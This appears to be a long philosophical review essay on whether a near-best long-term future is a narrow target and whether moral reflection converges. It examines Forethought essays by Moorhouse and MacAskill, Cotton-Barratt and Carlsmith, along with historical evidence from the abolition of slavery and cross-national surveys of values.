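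Unbounded views set no limit on how good a world could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible of these views are linear, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that settled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. If they are right, a civilisation that settled the other galaxies would still have to put them to very nearly the best use to achieve most of the possible value.

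Their direct evidence for this last point is thin. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell and Dostoevsky on moments of ecstasy worth years of ordinary life, but suspect both men were exaggerating.

Linear views imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This awkward implication is one reason to think that value is bounded, so that no possible world exceeds some fixed amount of goodness. A civilisation might then get close to the maximum without doing everything right. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are still fussy.

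If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, humanity is probably adding a tiny amount to a huge total, because vast numbers of other civilisations likely exist. A curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the value humanity adds would still be roughly proportional to the resources it uses well. The view is then fussy for the same reasons that linear views are.

The ceiling might instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. In that case, a lot depends on whether goods and bads have separate limits. As a made-up example, let x star systems of flourishing be worth x/(1 + x) and x star systems of misery be worth −x/(1 + x). One flourishing star system is then worth 0.5, half the ceiling of 1. Now suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable star systems, one with misery and the rest with flourishing. If goods and bads have separate limits, the goods are worth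 almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.5, so the one bad star system halves the future's value. If the limit instead applies to the balance of goods over bads, the total is still almost exactly 1.

Only views that put a low ceiling on the balance of goods over bads are easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find these hard to believe. On such views, if the goods and bads in a universe exactly cancel out, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. If nothing limits how bad the future could be, these views may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a near-best one. These problems are serious, but linear views have serious problems too. Someone who is confident that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be might reasonably keep that judgement and distrust their intuitions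 about millions of galaxies.

People who are unsure which view is right also need a way to weigh the views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who is equally confident in one linear view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future, and two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. If all three views value extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia just qualifies as mostly great. They reject this method because it makes the weight of the linear view depend on the size of the universe. Cosmologists began to realise in the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, and anyone using the method would have had to cut the linear view's influence on ordinary choices by the same factor. Moorhouse and MacAskill find methods that give the linear view more weight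 more plausible, but they don't firmly conclude which method is correct.

Even if the correct view is fussy, a great future may not require getting many separate decisions right. If one use of resources is far better than all the others, almost all of the future's value could depend on a single choice. A civilisation choosing at random would still almost certainly not pick the best use, so Cotton-Barratt's conclusion could be right even though he would be wrong about there being many decisions to get right.

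### Reaching a great future without aiming at it

A narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a working aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to make them fly. Animals also evolved wings more than once without anyone aiming for them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether civilisation might reach a great future in a similar way. They imagine a ship bound for an island, with sailors who don't care about getting there but are paid only if they do their jobs. The ship may still arrive, because the wages give the sailors a reason to sail it there.

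Self-interest might make that connection. Adam Smith observed that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence. Humanity has become vastly richer over the past few centuries, though very few people were trying to enrich humanity as a whole. If most people came to understand what is truly good for them, perhaps they would make the future great in the same way, by pursuing it.

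Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that wealth is a special case. Two people who trade can both become richer, and each can easily see why money is useful. But people pursuing their own interests have little reason to create more happy lives, and may create digital servants with poor lives if this benefits them. Some valuable things, such as wild nature, may not be good for anyone in particular. People may also misjudge what is good for them. For example, even if pleasure is all that matters, many people would refuse to become machines for producing it.

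Moorhouse and MacAskill do describe a view on which self-interest would work better. If the future's value is just the total wellbeing in it, and having a good experience makes a person more likely to recognise it as good, then people pursuing their own good might all end up seeking the same excellent experiences. They see some merit in these assumptions but don't think anyone should be confident in them. Even then, the best experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours, much as a bat cannot know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, and self-interested people would have no reason to create such minds.

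The evolution of flight is an even weaker parallel. Wings evolved over millions of generations because animals that could fly, or partly fly, often left more offspring. For a great future to evolve in the same way, better societies would have to outcompete worse ones at every stage, and there would have to be enough rounds of competition before anything important became permanent.

A great future could also be a by-product of other goals. Whatever people want, they will probably need knowledge and engineering, and they will try to satisfy their own preferences. If some of these are good in themselves, the future will contain a lot of value that nobody produced for its own sake. Forethought's essay compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who just wants to be well read. Bob buys plenty of books but stops long before Alice. A civilisation that values knowledge only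 as a tool would likewise stop once it knew enough for its purposes, and it might have no use at all for other things that matter.

By-products could therefore make the future very good in absolute terms, but on a fussy view they would probably not make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future where some people aim at the good and bargain with the rest, which still involves some deliberate steering.

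### Why not just improve things locally?

In the 2026 discussion thread with Moorhouse, a commenter named Rafael accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target but questioned whether anyone should aim at them. He compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, with a near-best future as an island. Moorhouse and MacAskill are themselves pessimistic about reaching the island. Rafael argued that people will probably miss it whether they sail for it or work on the ship so that it reliably moves into better waters, but that working on the ship will make life better along the way. He favours reshaping institutions, technology and even human moral psychology.

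In his reply in the thread, Moorhouse conceded that the island analogy ignores what life is like on board and that the possible futures may not divide neatly into success and failure. He also thought it fairly plausible that the plan with the best chance of a great future could be a bad plan overall, such as concentrating power massively and hoping that whoever ends up with it chooses well. He recommends asking whether an action makes a great future more likely, but only as a rule of thumb for increasing expected value. He added that an action can have the highest expected value and still be wrong.

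Rafael's objection is weaker as a claim about expected value. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 and the default future 10. A reform certain to raise the default to 12 adds 2. A project that raises the chance of the best feasible future by 3 percentage points, and otherwise changes nothing, adds 0.03 × 90, or 2.7. If it raised the chance by only 2 points, it would add 1.8, less than the reform. But on a linear view, the default might be worth 0.0001 instead of 10, and even doubling it would add almost nothing. Rafael leans towards a form of utilitarianism that is fussy in this way, so he needs another reason to prefer local improvement, such as a refusal to stake so much on small probabilities.

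The two approaches may recommend much the same things in practice. Moorhouse hopes they do, and notes that concentrated power looks bad under both. Reliably moving society into better situations also requires people who can tell which situations are better, and who will change course when they learn they were wrong. This is close to a good reflective process, and Cotton-Barratt doesn't ask anyone to choose a final goal now.

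Sometimes, though, local improvements lead away from the best futures, just as a hiker in fog who always walks uphill can move away from the highest peak. Rafael himself pointed to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who discusses cases where the nearest improvement is in the opposite direction from the ideal.

### From necessity to priority

Cotton-Barratt's argument is strong if a fussy moral view is correct and serious mistakes are easy to make. It is much weaker if losses add rather than multiply, or if prosperity tends to correct mistakes on its own. At most, the argument shows that a great future needs good reflection, which leaves open whether people should work on reflection or on something else. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, a 5 per cent chance of establishing a good process if it survives, and a 60 per cent chance of a great future if it does both, with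 no other route to one. Survival and a good process are then equally necessary, but an extra percentage point on the chance of a good process adds 0.48 points to the chance of a great future, while an extra point on survival adds only 0.03. Work on survival would still do more good if the same effort could raise the chance of survival by more than sixteen times as many points as it could raise the chance of a good process.

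## Whether reflection leads people to the same values, and to the right ones

The examples in the previous section gave a civilisation with a good reflective process a 60 per cent chance of a great future. That figure assumes that careful reflection usually leads to the right values. Suppose instead that it leads to any of twenty moral views, all equally likely and each worthless by the standards of the others. Only one in twenty reflective civilisations then reaches the right view, and the chance of a great future falls from 60 per cent to 3 per cent. A civilisation that never reflects has a 0.1 per cent chance, so reflection still makes a great future thirty times as likely, but it adds less than three percentage points. Most of the difference between good and bad futures would then come from whatever led each civilisation to its view, such as the values it began with or who held power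 while it was reflecting.

### What has to converge

*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, uses the term WAM-convergence for the result that would justify more optimism: widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Convergence is widespread if it includes most people with power, accurate if the view they come to share is correct, and motivational if that view moves them to act. Each condition can fail while the other two hold. A whole society might agree on a false religion, a few philosophers might find the truth and persuade nobody, or everyone might know what is right and do something else.

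The agreement doesn't have to be perfect. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a future near-best if it achieves at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one, and mostly great if it achieves at least half. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider only reasonably good conditions, in which nothing such as extinction or early lock-in has already ruled out the best futures.

The motivation they have in mind is to promote the good de dicto, which means wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice spends her evenings raising money for the poor because she thinks this is the best thing she can do. She then reads an argument, which she can't fault, that she would do far more good by spending those evenings campaigning for better treatment of chickens. Perhaps she carries on as before, because helping the poor was what she cared about all along. Philosophers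 would then say that she wanted to do good de re. If she switches to the chickens, she wanted to do good de dicto, and she already had a reason to look for such arguments before she read this one. Until she reads the argument, nobody could tell from her behavior which motivation she has.

Many academic philosophers dislike the de dicto motive because they think it makes a fetish of morality, an objection for which Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bernard Williams. A good father comforts his crying son because the boy is upset, and it would be odd if he did it because comforting children is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people are unlikely to hit a narrow target unless enough of them are aiming at it. Both points could be right. Fathers don't need the de dicto motive to comfort their children, but a civilisation could still need people who would change its plans for distant galaxies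 if they learned that the plans were mistaken.

MacAskill was surprised by how many people expect something like WAM-convergence, including some who are fairly antirealist about morality. They think even a world ruled by one person would have quite a good chance of a near-best future, because the ruler would eventually work out what is good and want to bring it about. If they are right, the reflective dictatorship that worried Cotton-Barratt is much less dangerous than it looks, and who holds power matters much less.

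### How deep present agreement goes

People already agree about a good deal, though Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement may not last. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes turn out to be about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because one expects families to put pressure on the dying and the other doesn't.

One reason is that different theories of wellbeing have much the same practical implications only until people can design minds. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying people's preferences will both fund a hospital today. They agree about which improvements to make first, and those happen to be the only ones that anyone currently has the means to make.

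People also have strong reasons to conform. Those who express very unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others, and outward conformity often becomes sincere belief. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious practice until the US federal government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement produced by such pressure is weak evidence that the same people would agree if they were rich, secure and far from their neighbours.

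People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot and each go ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as Brownian motion, the jittery movement of a pollen grain in water. Each view wanders at random on a plane from a shared starting point. After a time t,

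expected distance from the start ∝ √t,

and the expected distance between two views is √2 times as large. Reflecting for a hundred times as long therefore leaves people ten times as far apart.

This is much slower than the example of the walkers suggests. After a hundred miles, two people walking in different straight lines would be about 16,000 times as far apart as they were after ten metres, while two people wandering at random would be only about 127 times as far apart.

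The gap grows without limit in both cases because neither model includes anything that draws people's views together. Suppose that each century of reflection moves a person's view by a random step and also removes a tenth of its distance from the truth. Along any one dimension, the typical error then levels off at about 2.3 times the size of a single random step. If strong intuitions instead draw each person towards a different point, their views will stabilise without converging. So the random walk model is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but it can't show that reflection is a random walk. Past moral progress might be evidence of a pull towards the truth, though it has other possible explanations.

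Technology could also widen the range of values that people reach through reflection. Some people may stay roughly as they are, while others enhance their bodies or upload their minds to computers and then modify themselves in many different ways. They may also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. Two people who start out very similar could then become far more different than any two people are today.

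### Better advice and greater wealth

Perhaps people disagree about ethics because they are bad at it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI systems will very probably reason about ethics better than any human. Each person might be able to run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. This would remove most factual mistakes and errors that people recognise as soon as someone points them out. If these mistakes cause most moral disagreement, better advice would bring people much closer together.

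But people have to want the advice. A politician usually picks advisers who share their outlook, and asks them how to act on it, not whether it is fundamentally wrong. Someone could likewise let an AI adviser question everything except a scripture, or the special importance of biological humans. Others would listen to the advice but not follow it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. Few people would decide against buying it, even if they strongly suspected that after countless years of reflection they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger.

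An adviser could try to explain the reasoning, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon, unless they already want to defer to their more reflective self. Coherent extrapolated volition would avoid this problem only by acting on conclusions that people can't understand and may not want.

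Greater wealth might supply the motivation. Let x be what a person spends on themselves and y what they spend on doing good, and suppose their utility is

U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where each extra unit of x adds less than the one before. If f(x) is 20√x, for example, an extra unit spent on themselves is worth more than one given away until x reaches 100, and worth less after that. Someone with 100 units therefore gives nothing. With 1,000 units the same person gives 90 per cent, and with a million they give 99.99 per cent, though their preferences haven't changed at all.

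Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a good argument that very rich people will spend most of their resources on whichever of their desires is hardest to satisfy. They doubt that this desire will always be altruistic. Some people might want to own galaxies as others collect stamps, or to have more shrines to themselves than a rival has. As weak evidence, they estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5 per cent real return, that wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so they give away about 6 per cent of that income.

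In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so philanthropy may be 20 to 50 per cent of their spending. This makes them look much more generous, but we can't infer much from either figure about people a million times richer. Even people who give away nearly everything can give it to the wrong cause.

Patience might favour altruists too. People who care about others no matter when they live have more reason to save, so their share of the world's wealth could grow. If their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and everyone else's by 3 per cent, then after 500 years theirs will have grown about 15,000 times as much. However, a patient fanatic would benefit just as much from compound interest, and people may make the most important decisions long before then.

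### If moral realism is true

*Convergence and Compromise* presents a dilemma as its main argument against expecting WAM-convergence. If moral realism is true, people might come to agree on the moral truth but not care enough to act on it. If it is false, people's ideals will be closer to what they already want, but will probably differ from person to person.

If moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs because there is a moral truth for everyone to discover. But if that truth doesn't depend on what people want, they may not like it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to strike most people as very weird, perhaps alien.

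Whether people would act on the moral truth depends partly on how moral belief relates to motivation. Internalists hold that anyone who believes stealing is wrong is, other things being equal, more averse to stealing. If they are right, learning the moral truth would tend to motivate people, and some might avoid learning it for that reason, as they avoid a friend who is likely to lecture them about giving to charity. Externalists hold that someone can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. On that view, a whole society might learn the truth and carry on as before, just as many people already accept that they ought to give to charity but never do.

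This is a convincing argument that realism doesn't guarantee WAM-convergence, but it isn't strong evidence that convergence would fail. A realist may think that ordinary moral judgements are rough evidence of the moral truth, so the truth can't be entirely unlike them. People also can't easily avoid a conclusion without some idea of what it is, and in a society that argues in public, it is even harder to keep the conclusion from everyone. And if people become extremely rich, a weak motive to do good might be enough, provided their other desires are easier to satisfy.

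### If it is false

Among antirealist views, Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, which holds that what is good depends on the attitudes of the person judging. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another for Alice if she prefers it. Accurate convergence, by her standards, would then require powerful people in the future to share her current preferences, including her preference that she in particular should not starve, and they can't also share everyone else's preferences.

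A more sophisticated subjectivist would say that Alice should want whatever she would want after ideal reflection. Her ideal way of reflecting might match other people's if one way were objectively correct. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that any values are objectively correct, and they have much the same reason to doubt that any way of reflecting is. If everyone may reflect however they like, their conclusions will depend on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "free parameters", which are choices that neither facts nor logic can settle.

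Suppose that Bea and Carl have reflected for a thousand years and have both become classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, no matter whose it is. They now have a galaxy to fill with happy minds and must decide what those minds will feel. Bea thinks the best experience is something like listening to music, while Carl thinks it is more like solving a difficult problem. Derek Parfit, whom Moorhouse and MacAskill quote, argued that pleasures like these have no distinctive quality in common. If he was right, Bea can't show Carl that her favourite contains more pleasure.

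They also need to agree on what size and type of brain produces the most pleasure from a given amount of resources. If the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others, Carl's galaxy probably loses most of its potential value by Bea's standards, and so does hers by his.

An antirealist might answer that all minds are drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, so Bea and Carl could agree to create whichever experience attracts a mind most strongly. But people often value experiences that don't attract them, such as leaving their comfort zone. They also value some experiences that other people find unpleasant, such as hard exercise or a sad film.

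People who aren't classical utilitarians have even more to settle. They may need to decide which theory of wellbeing is right, whether wild nature matters for its own sake, and exactly how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. They also have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple principle and how far they are willing to move from their starting views. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that relying on shared human preferences to settle all this is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

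Some commenters told Moorhouse and MacAskill that, after reflection, they expect to want other people to get what those people want, especially people who are like them now. Bea would then count Carl's galaxy as a success because it is what Carl wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this would help, but point out that Bea and Carl may both have changed beyond recognition by then. They compare Bea's confidence to that of a six-year-old who is certain that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

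The argument against convergence is therefore strong if subjectivism and a fussy moral view are both true, but much weaker if the moral view is easygoing. If Bea thought Carl's galaxy was worth 80 per cent as much as hers, the future could still be mostly great by her standards even if they never agreed. A subjectivist who mainly wants a good life for her friends and family, and no atrocities elsewhere, may not need anyone to converge with her.

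### Whether one person's reflections agree

Reflection might lead even one person to several different sets of values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), which examines the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of them would value. That had been something like his own best guess. He points out that it would be easy to idealise an AI whose goal of making paperclips is written in one part of its code, because its programmers could make it better informed and then check that the goal hadn't changed. Human values aren't written down anywhere. They are a tangle of feelings, habits and principles that idealisation is supposed to make coherent, so there is no original goal to check the result against.

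Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors. Asked whether anything in it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is "no." It warns him that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Galaxy Joe may have found something precious that Carlsmith can't yet understand, or it may have become as foreign to him as an AI that only wants to make paperclips.

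To decide which of these has happened, he would need to know the right way to idealise a person. One option is to use the same procedure for everyone, such as giving each person all the facts. But people could know all the facts and still not know how to choose between two things they value, and they might end up with different values if they learned the facts in a different order. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has no neutral way to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it.

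Another option is to let people choose the procedure they currently favour. However, they may be as undecided about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and under this approach their choice of procedure could never be mistaken. The remaining option is to use the procedure they would favour after ideal reflection, but that is circular, like asking voters to choose the best voting system by using the best voting system. A bad procedure could also too easily meet this standard, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

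Carlsmith allows that different procedures might lead to similar values, and that some vagueness would do no harm. For example, none of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to spend its resources eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake. But he ends up treating these selves as advisers who have authority over him only if he decides to give it to them. He thinks people partly create their values when they choose which idealised selves to trust.

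If he is right, good reflection could still correct factual mistakes and steer people away from futures that almost all their possible selves would reject. This might prevent some terrible outcomes. It would be less useful for identifying the best future, because there may be no single answer.

### Reasons to expect convergence

Cotton-Barratt writes in *Beyond Maxipok* that he mostly accepts some version of the thesis that morality converges. He gives no argument that different reflective processes would lead to the same conclusions about what is right.

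A better-developed case rests on the idea that having a good experience makes a person more likely to recognise it as good. Pain seems similar, since it is hard to imagine someone being in intense pain without thinking that they are. If goodness is just as obvious, beings with very different values could come to agree, and Bea and Carl could settle their argument by trying each other's favourite experience. But people who take up a new drug or religion also report discovering how good it is, and others doubt that they have discovered anything.

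One could also argue that any system that learns several values will sometimes find that they conflict, and may resolve the conflicts by something like moral philosophy. An AI system might then reason about its values much as people do. But the same method can lead to different conclusions, as it did for Bea and Carl, who agreed about nearly everything and still wanted different galaxies.

Paul Christiano (2013) described a more modest hope in *Why might the future be good?* that doesn't depend on moral discovery. Future people will want good lives for themselves and will bargain with one another to get them. Christiano expected to like the world they create because his values roughly match their combined preferences. A rough match would be enough on an easygoing view, but not on a fussy one.

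### A weaker premise

Cotton-Barratt adds that his conclusions don't depend on actual convergence. It would be enough if, given what we know now, we were roughly indifferent between various adequate decision-making processes.

People can be indifferent between reflective processes that lead to very different moral views. Suppose that ten processes would end in ten different views, and Alice thinks each is equally likely to reach the one she would endorse. She then has no reason to prefer any of them, so she can join a campaign for good reflection without first deciding which process it should use.

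But this doesn't show that the campaign is worth much. Suppose a great future is worth 100 and a future without good reflection is worth 5. If all ten processes lead to great futures, setting one up adds 95. If only one does, and the other nine lead to futures worth nothing, each process has an expected value of 10, so setting one up adds just 5. Alice is indifferent between the ten processes in both cases, but she has nineteen times as much reason to work on reflection if all ten lead to great futures.

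Cotton-Barratt could say that a process leading to a worthless future isn't adequate. Alice can then safely be indifferent between adequate processes, but there may be very few of them. His argument also requires humanity to have more than a tiny chance of setting up an adequate process. If different processes lead to different values, that chance may be much smaller than he thinks.

The premise is fairly plausible if moral realism is true. Two processes that are equally good at finding the truth, and equally likely to act on it, are equally worth having, and someone who doesn't yet know the truth has little reason to favour either. The premise is less plausible if subjectivism is true, because a process that starts from Alice's values is more likely to reach conclusions she would approve of. A devout believer won't be indifferent between a process that takes scripture as settled and one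 that might discard it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people who are very unsure of their values mostly stand to gain from deferring to reflection, but those who are sure of them can lose something important.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection. People might therefore be more willing to accept a widely endorsed process now than after they have reflected and learned which process favours their side. This is a reason to agree on a process early, although Cotton-Barratt gives good reasons not to choose one yet.

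### Who converges with whom

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three possibilities for what would happen under good conditions:

- **Almost no convergence.** Beings with different preferences hardly ever converge on the correct view and act on it.
- **Human convergence.** Humans generally converge with one another, but AI systems and aliens generally don't converge with humans.
- **Broad convergence.** A fairly large share of humans, AI systems and aliens would converge.

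Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that human convergence is less plausible than it looks. Many people believe in it, and since humans have similar brains and needs, it seems natural to trust other people's reflection much more than a machine's. But if a mostly great future is a very narrow target, similar brains aren't enough to lead everyone to it, as Bea and Carl found. Something about the world would have to draw people towards the correct view, such as much stronger arguments for it or the felt goodness of certain experiences, and that would probably draw AI systems and aliens too. The same reasoning applies to anyone who expects convergence only among people of their own nation, religion or moral outlook.

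In a later essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith raises a similar problem for people who fear that a powerful AI with values slightly different from ours would ruin the future. He asks how much people's values differ, and whether they would still agree if those people became enormously powerful. If a small difference between an AI's values and ours would be disastrous, anyone who trusts other humans with that much power has to explain why small differences between people wouldn't be.

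There are at least two ways to defend human convergence. One is to say that recognising what is good requires certain capacities. If people learn that pleasure is good by feeling it, a machine that feels nothing might understand every argument and remain unmoved. Humans could then converge with one another and perhaps with some aliens, but not with that machine. The other is to deny that the target is so narrow. Shared human preferences may be too vague to pick out the best experience in the universe, but precise enough to favour a happy civilisation over a galaxy of paperclips. That would fit Cotton-Barratt's intuition that other humans in charge would not be like paperclippers to him. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says only that trusting future processes to converge on what is valuable, or to imitate one's own ideal reflection, is less tenable than it first appears,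 though he doesn't think such views are doomed.

These possibilities give people different reasons to care about reflection. Under broad convergence, how well those in charge reflect matters a great deal, and who they are matters much less. Under human convergence, it also matters that humans stay in charge. Under almost no convergence, people gain little from others reflecting well unless they can trade with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think decisions should give broad convergence more weight than its probability alone suggests, because more is at stake if it is true. They don't expect most people to reach the correct view and act on it. They put more hope in partial convergence, in which a minority does so and bargains with everyone else.

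## Evidence from moral history and experiments on deliberation

People have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years, so there is some evidence about what reflection does to their values. History contains large and lasting changes in values, but so much else changed at the same time that the effect of reflection is hard to isolate. Experiments can isolate it better, but they usually last only a few days. With either kind of evidence, nobody can call a change an improvement without relying on some moral view. The abolition of slavery is a good place to start because almost everyone now agrees that it was an improvement.

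### The abolition of slavery

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent the local Quakers a protest against slavery, asking whether they would be willing to be slaves themselves. The local meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and referred it to a higher meeting, which referred it to the yearly meeting, which set it aside. Fifty years later, Quakers expelled Benjamin Lay, who had denounced slave-owning members in print. But in 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting began to discipline members who traded in slaves, and in 1776 it barred them from owning any.

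The Pennsylvania Quakers had most of what a good reflective process needs. They already believed that there was something of God in everyone, they met regularly, so members could keep raising the subject of slavery, and they could expel people who ignored the group's decisions. Even so, 88 years passed between the Germantown petition against slavery in 1688 and the Quakers' ban on slaveholding by members in 1776. They were also a small and unusual group, and their example doesn't explain why the British Empire later abolished slavery too.

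A national campaign against the slave trade began in London in 1787, and in 1792 Parliament received more than 500 petitions against the trade. It banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to free the slaves in most of the empire and to pay their owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economics explains most of Britain's turn against slavery. He held that the sugar colonies declined after American independence, and that British manufacturers who wanted free trade no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still growing in value when Parliament banned the slave trade, so the ban went against Britain's economic interests. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade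 cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for about sixty years.

If Drescher is right, the simplest economic explanation fails, but subtler ones might still hold. Thomas Haskell suggested that markets changed how people thought, and that merchants who had learned to keep long-term contracts and foresee distant consequences also began to feel responsible for distant suffering. If so, people did reflect, but commerce had prepared them to reach their conclusion.

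Christopher Leslie Brown shows in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people in Britain disliked slavery for decades before anyone organised against it. He thinks the American Revolution changed this. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after losing the war, Britons could demonstrate their virtue by opposing the slave trade. They had more to gain from arguing against slavery, though the argument itself had not become much stronger. MacAskill drew on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was far from inevitable. Drescher's evidence that slavery was profitable also supports this view, because economic growth would not automatically have ended a profitable practice.

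Force also helped end slavery. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791 and won a war that ended with Haiti's independence in 1804. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last there. Many countries then gave up slave trading or slavery under pressure from Britain, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out. Brazil, for example, began to enforce a ban on importing slaves only in 1850, after British warships had attacked slave ships in its harbours. In the United States, southern politicians answered decades of moral argument with increasingly elaborate defences of slavery, and it took a civil war to end it.

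Dozens of countries abolished slavery, but if most of them were copying Britain or giving in to its pressure, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens. No one can say what share of abolition was due to reflection, because the moral argument achieved little until political conditions favored it, and those conditions would not have led to abolition without the argument. The history is good evidence that people sometimes make great sacrifices because of a moral argument, but it gives little reason to think that the argument would have been enough on its own.

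### Theories of moral progress

In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that societies with very different traditions have moved in the same liberal direction over several centuries, on matters such as slavery, torture and the status of women. He thinks the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering moral truths. If so, more reflection should continue the trend.

Philip Kitcher thinks there can be moral progress without any moral truths to discover. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats ethics as a social technology that our ancestors invented because they cared too little about one another to live together peacefully. He thinks ethics progresses when it helps people live together better. This often begins when people listen to someone they had been ignoring, and in *Moral Progress* (2021) Kitcher recommends discussions that include everyone a practice affects.

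Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell put more weight on circumstances. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when life is safe and withdraw it when outsiders seem to bring disease, violence or competition for food. On their view, argument can do a good deal to widen moral concern in a rich and peaceful society, but a demagogue can reverse this by making people feel threatened.

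Moorhouse and MacAskill offer rival explanations on which past progress is weak evidence about the future. The spread of liberal values may be a single historical trend that could easily have gone another way. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Or liberal values may have spread because liberal societies did better economically, an advantage they could lose once human labour has no economic value. Countries may also have conformed in order to trade more easily and avoid war. On any of these explanations, people with modern values would still see progress, because they judge history by the values it produced.

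They may also overlook changes for the worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, might regret that families have become so small. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms.

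Factory farming also raises the worry that moral progress depends on victims advocating for themselves. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and building movements, but chickens can't do any of this. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, and people who don't exist can't ask to be created. If self-advocacy was responsible for most past progress, progress may not extend to these cases, which raise the largest remaining questions.

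Buchanan and Powell's theory provides a partial answer. They count concern for animals as one of two great expansions of moral concern, alongside the equal status of all human beings, and animals did not win it by bargaining. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it voted to free the empire's slaves. So people sometimes act for those who can't speak for themselves. But the number of animals living in bad conditions has grown enormously since then, which suggests that such concern is much weaker when acting on it would be expensive.

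### Are the world's values converging?

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite its finding that as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work, people shift from traditional to secular values, and from emphasising survival to emphasising self-expression. This provides some support for Huemer's trend, but countries can all move in the same direction and still grow further apart.

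Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured how much values differ between countries, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and calculated how spread out the national averages were. The spread grew for 27 of the 40. It grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children.

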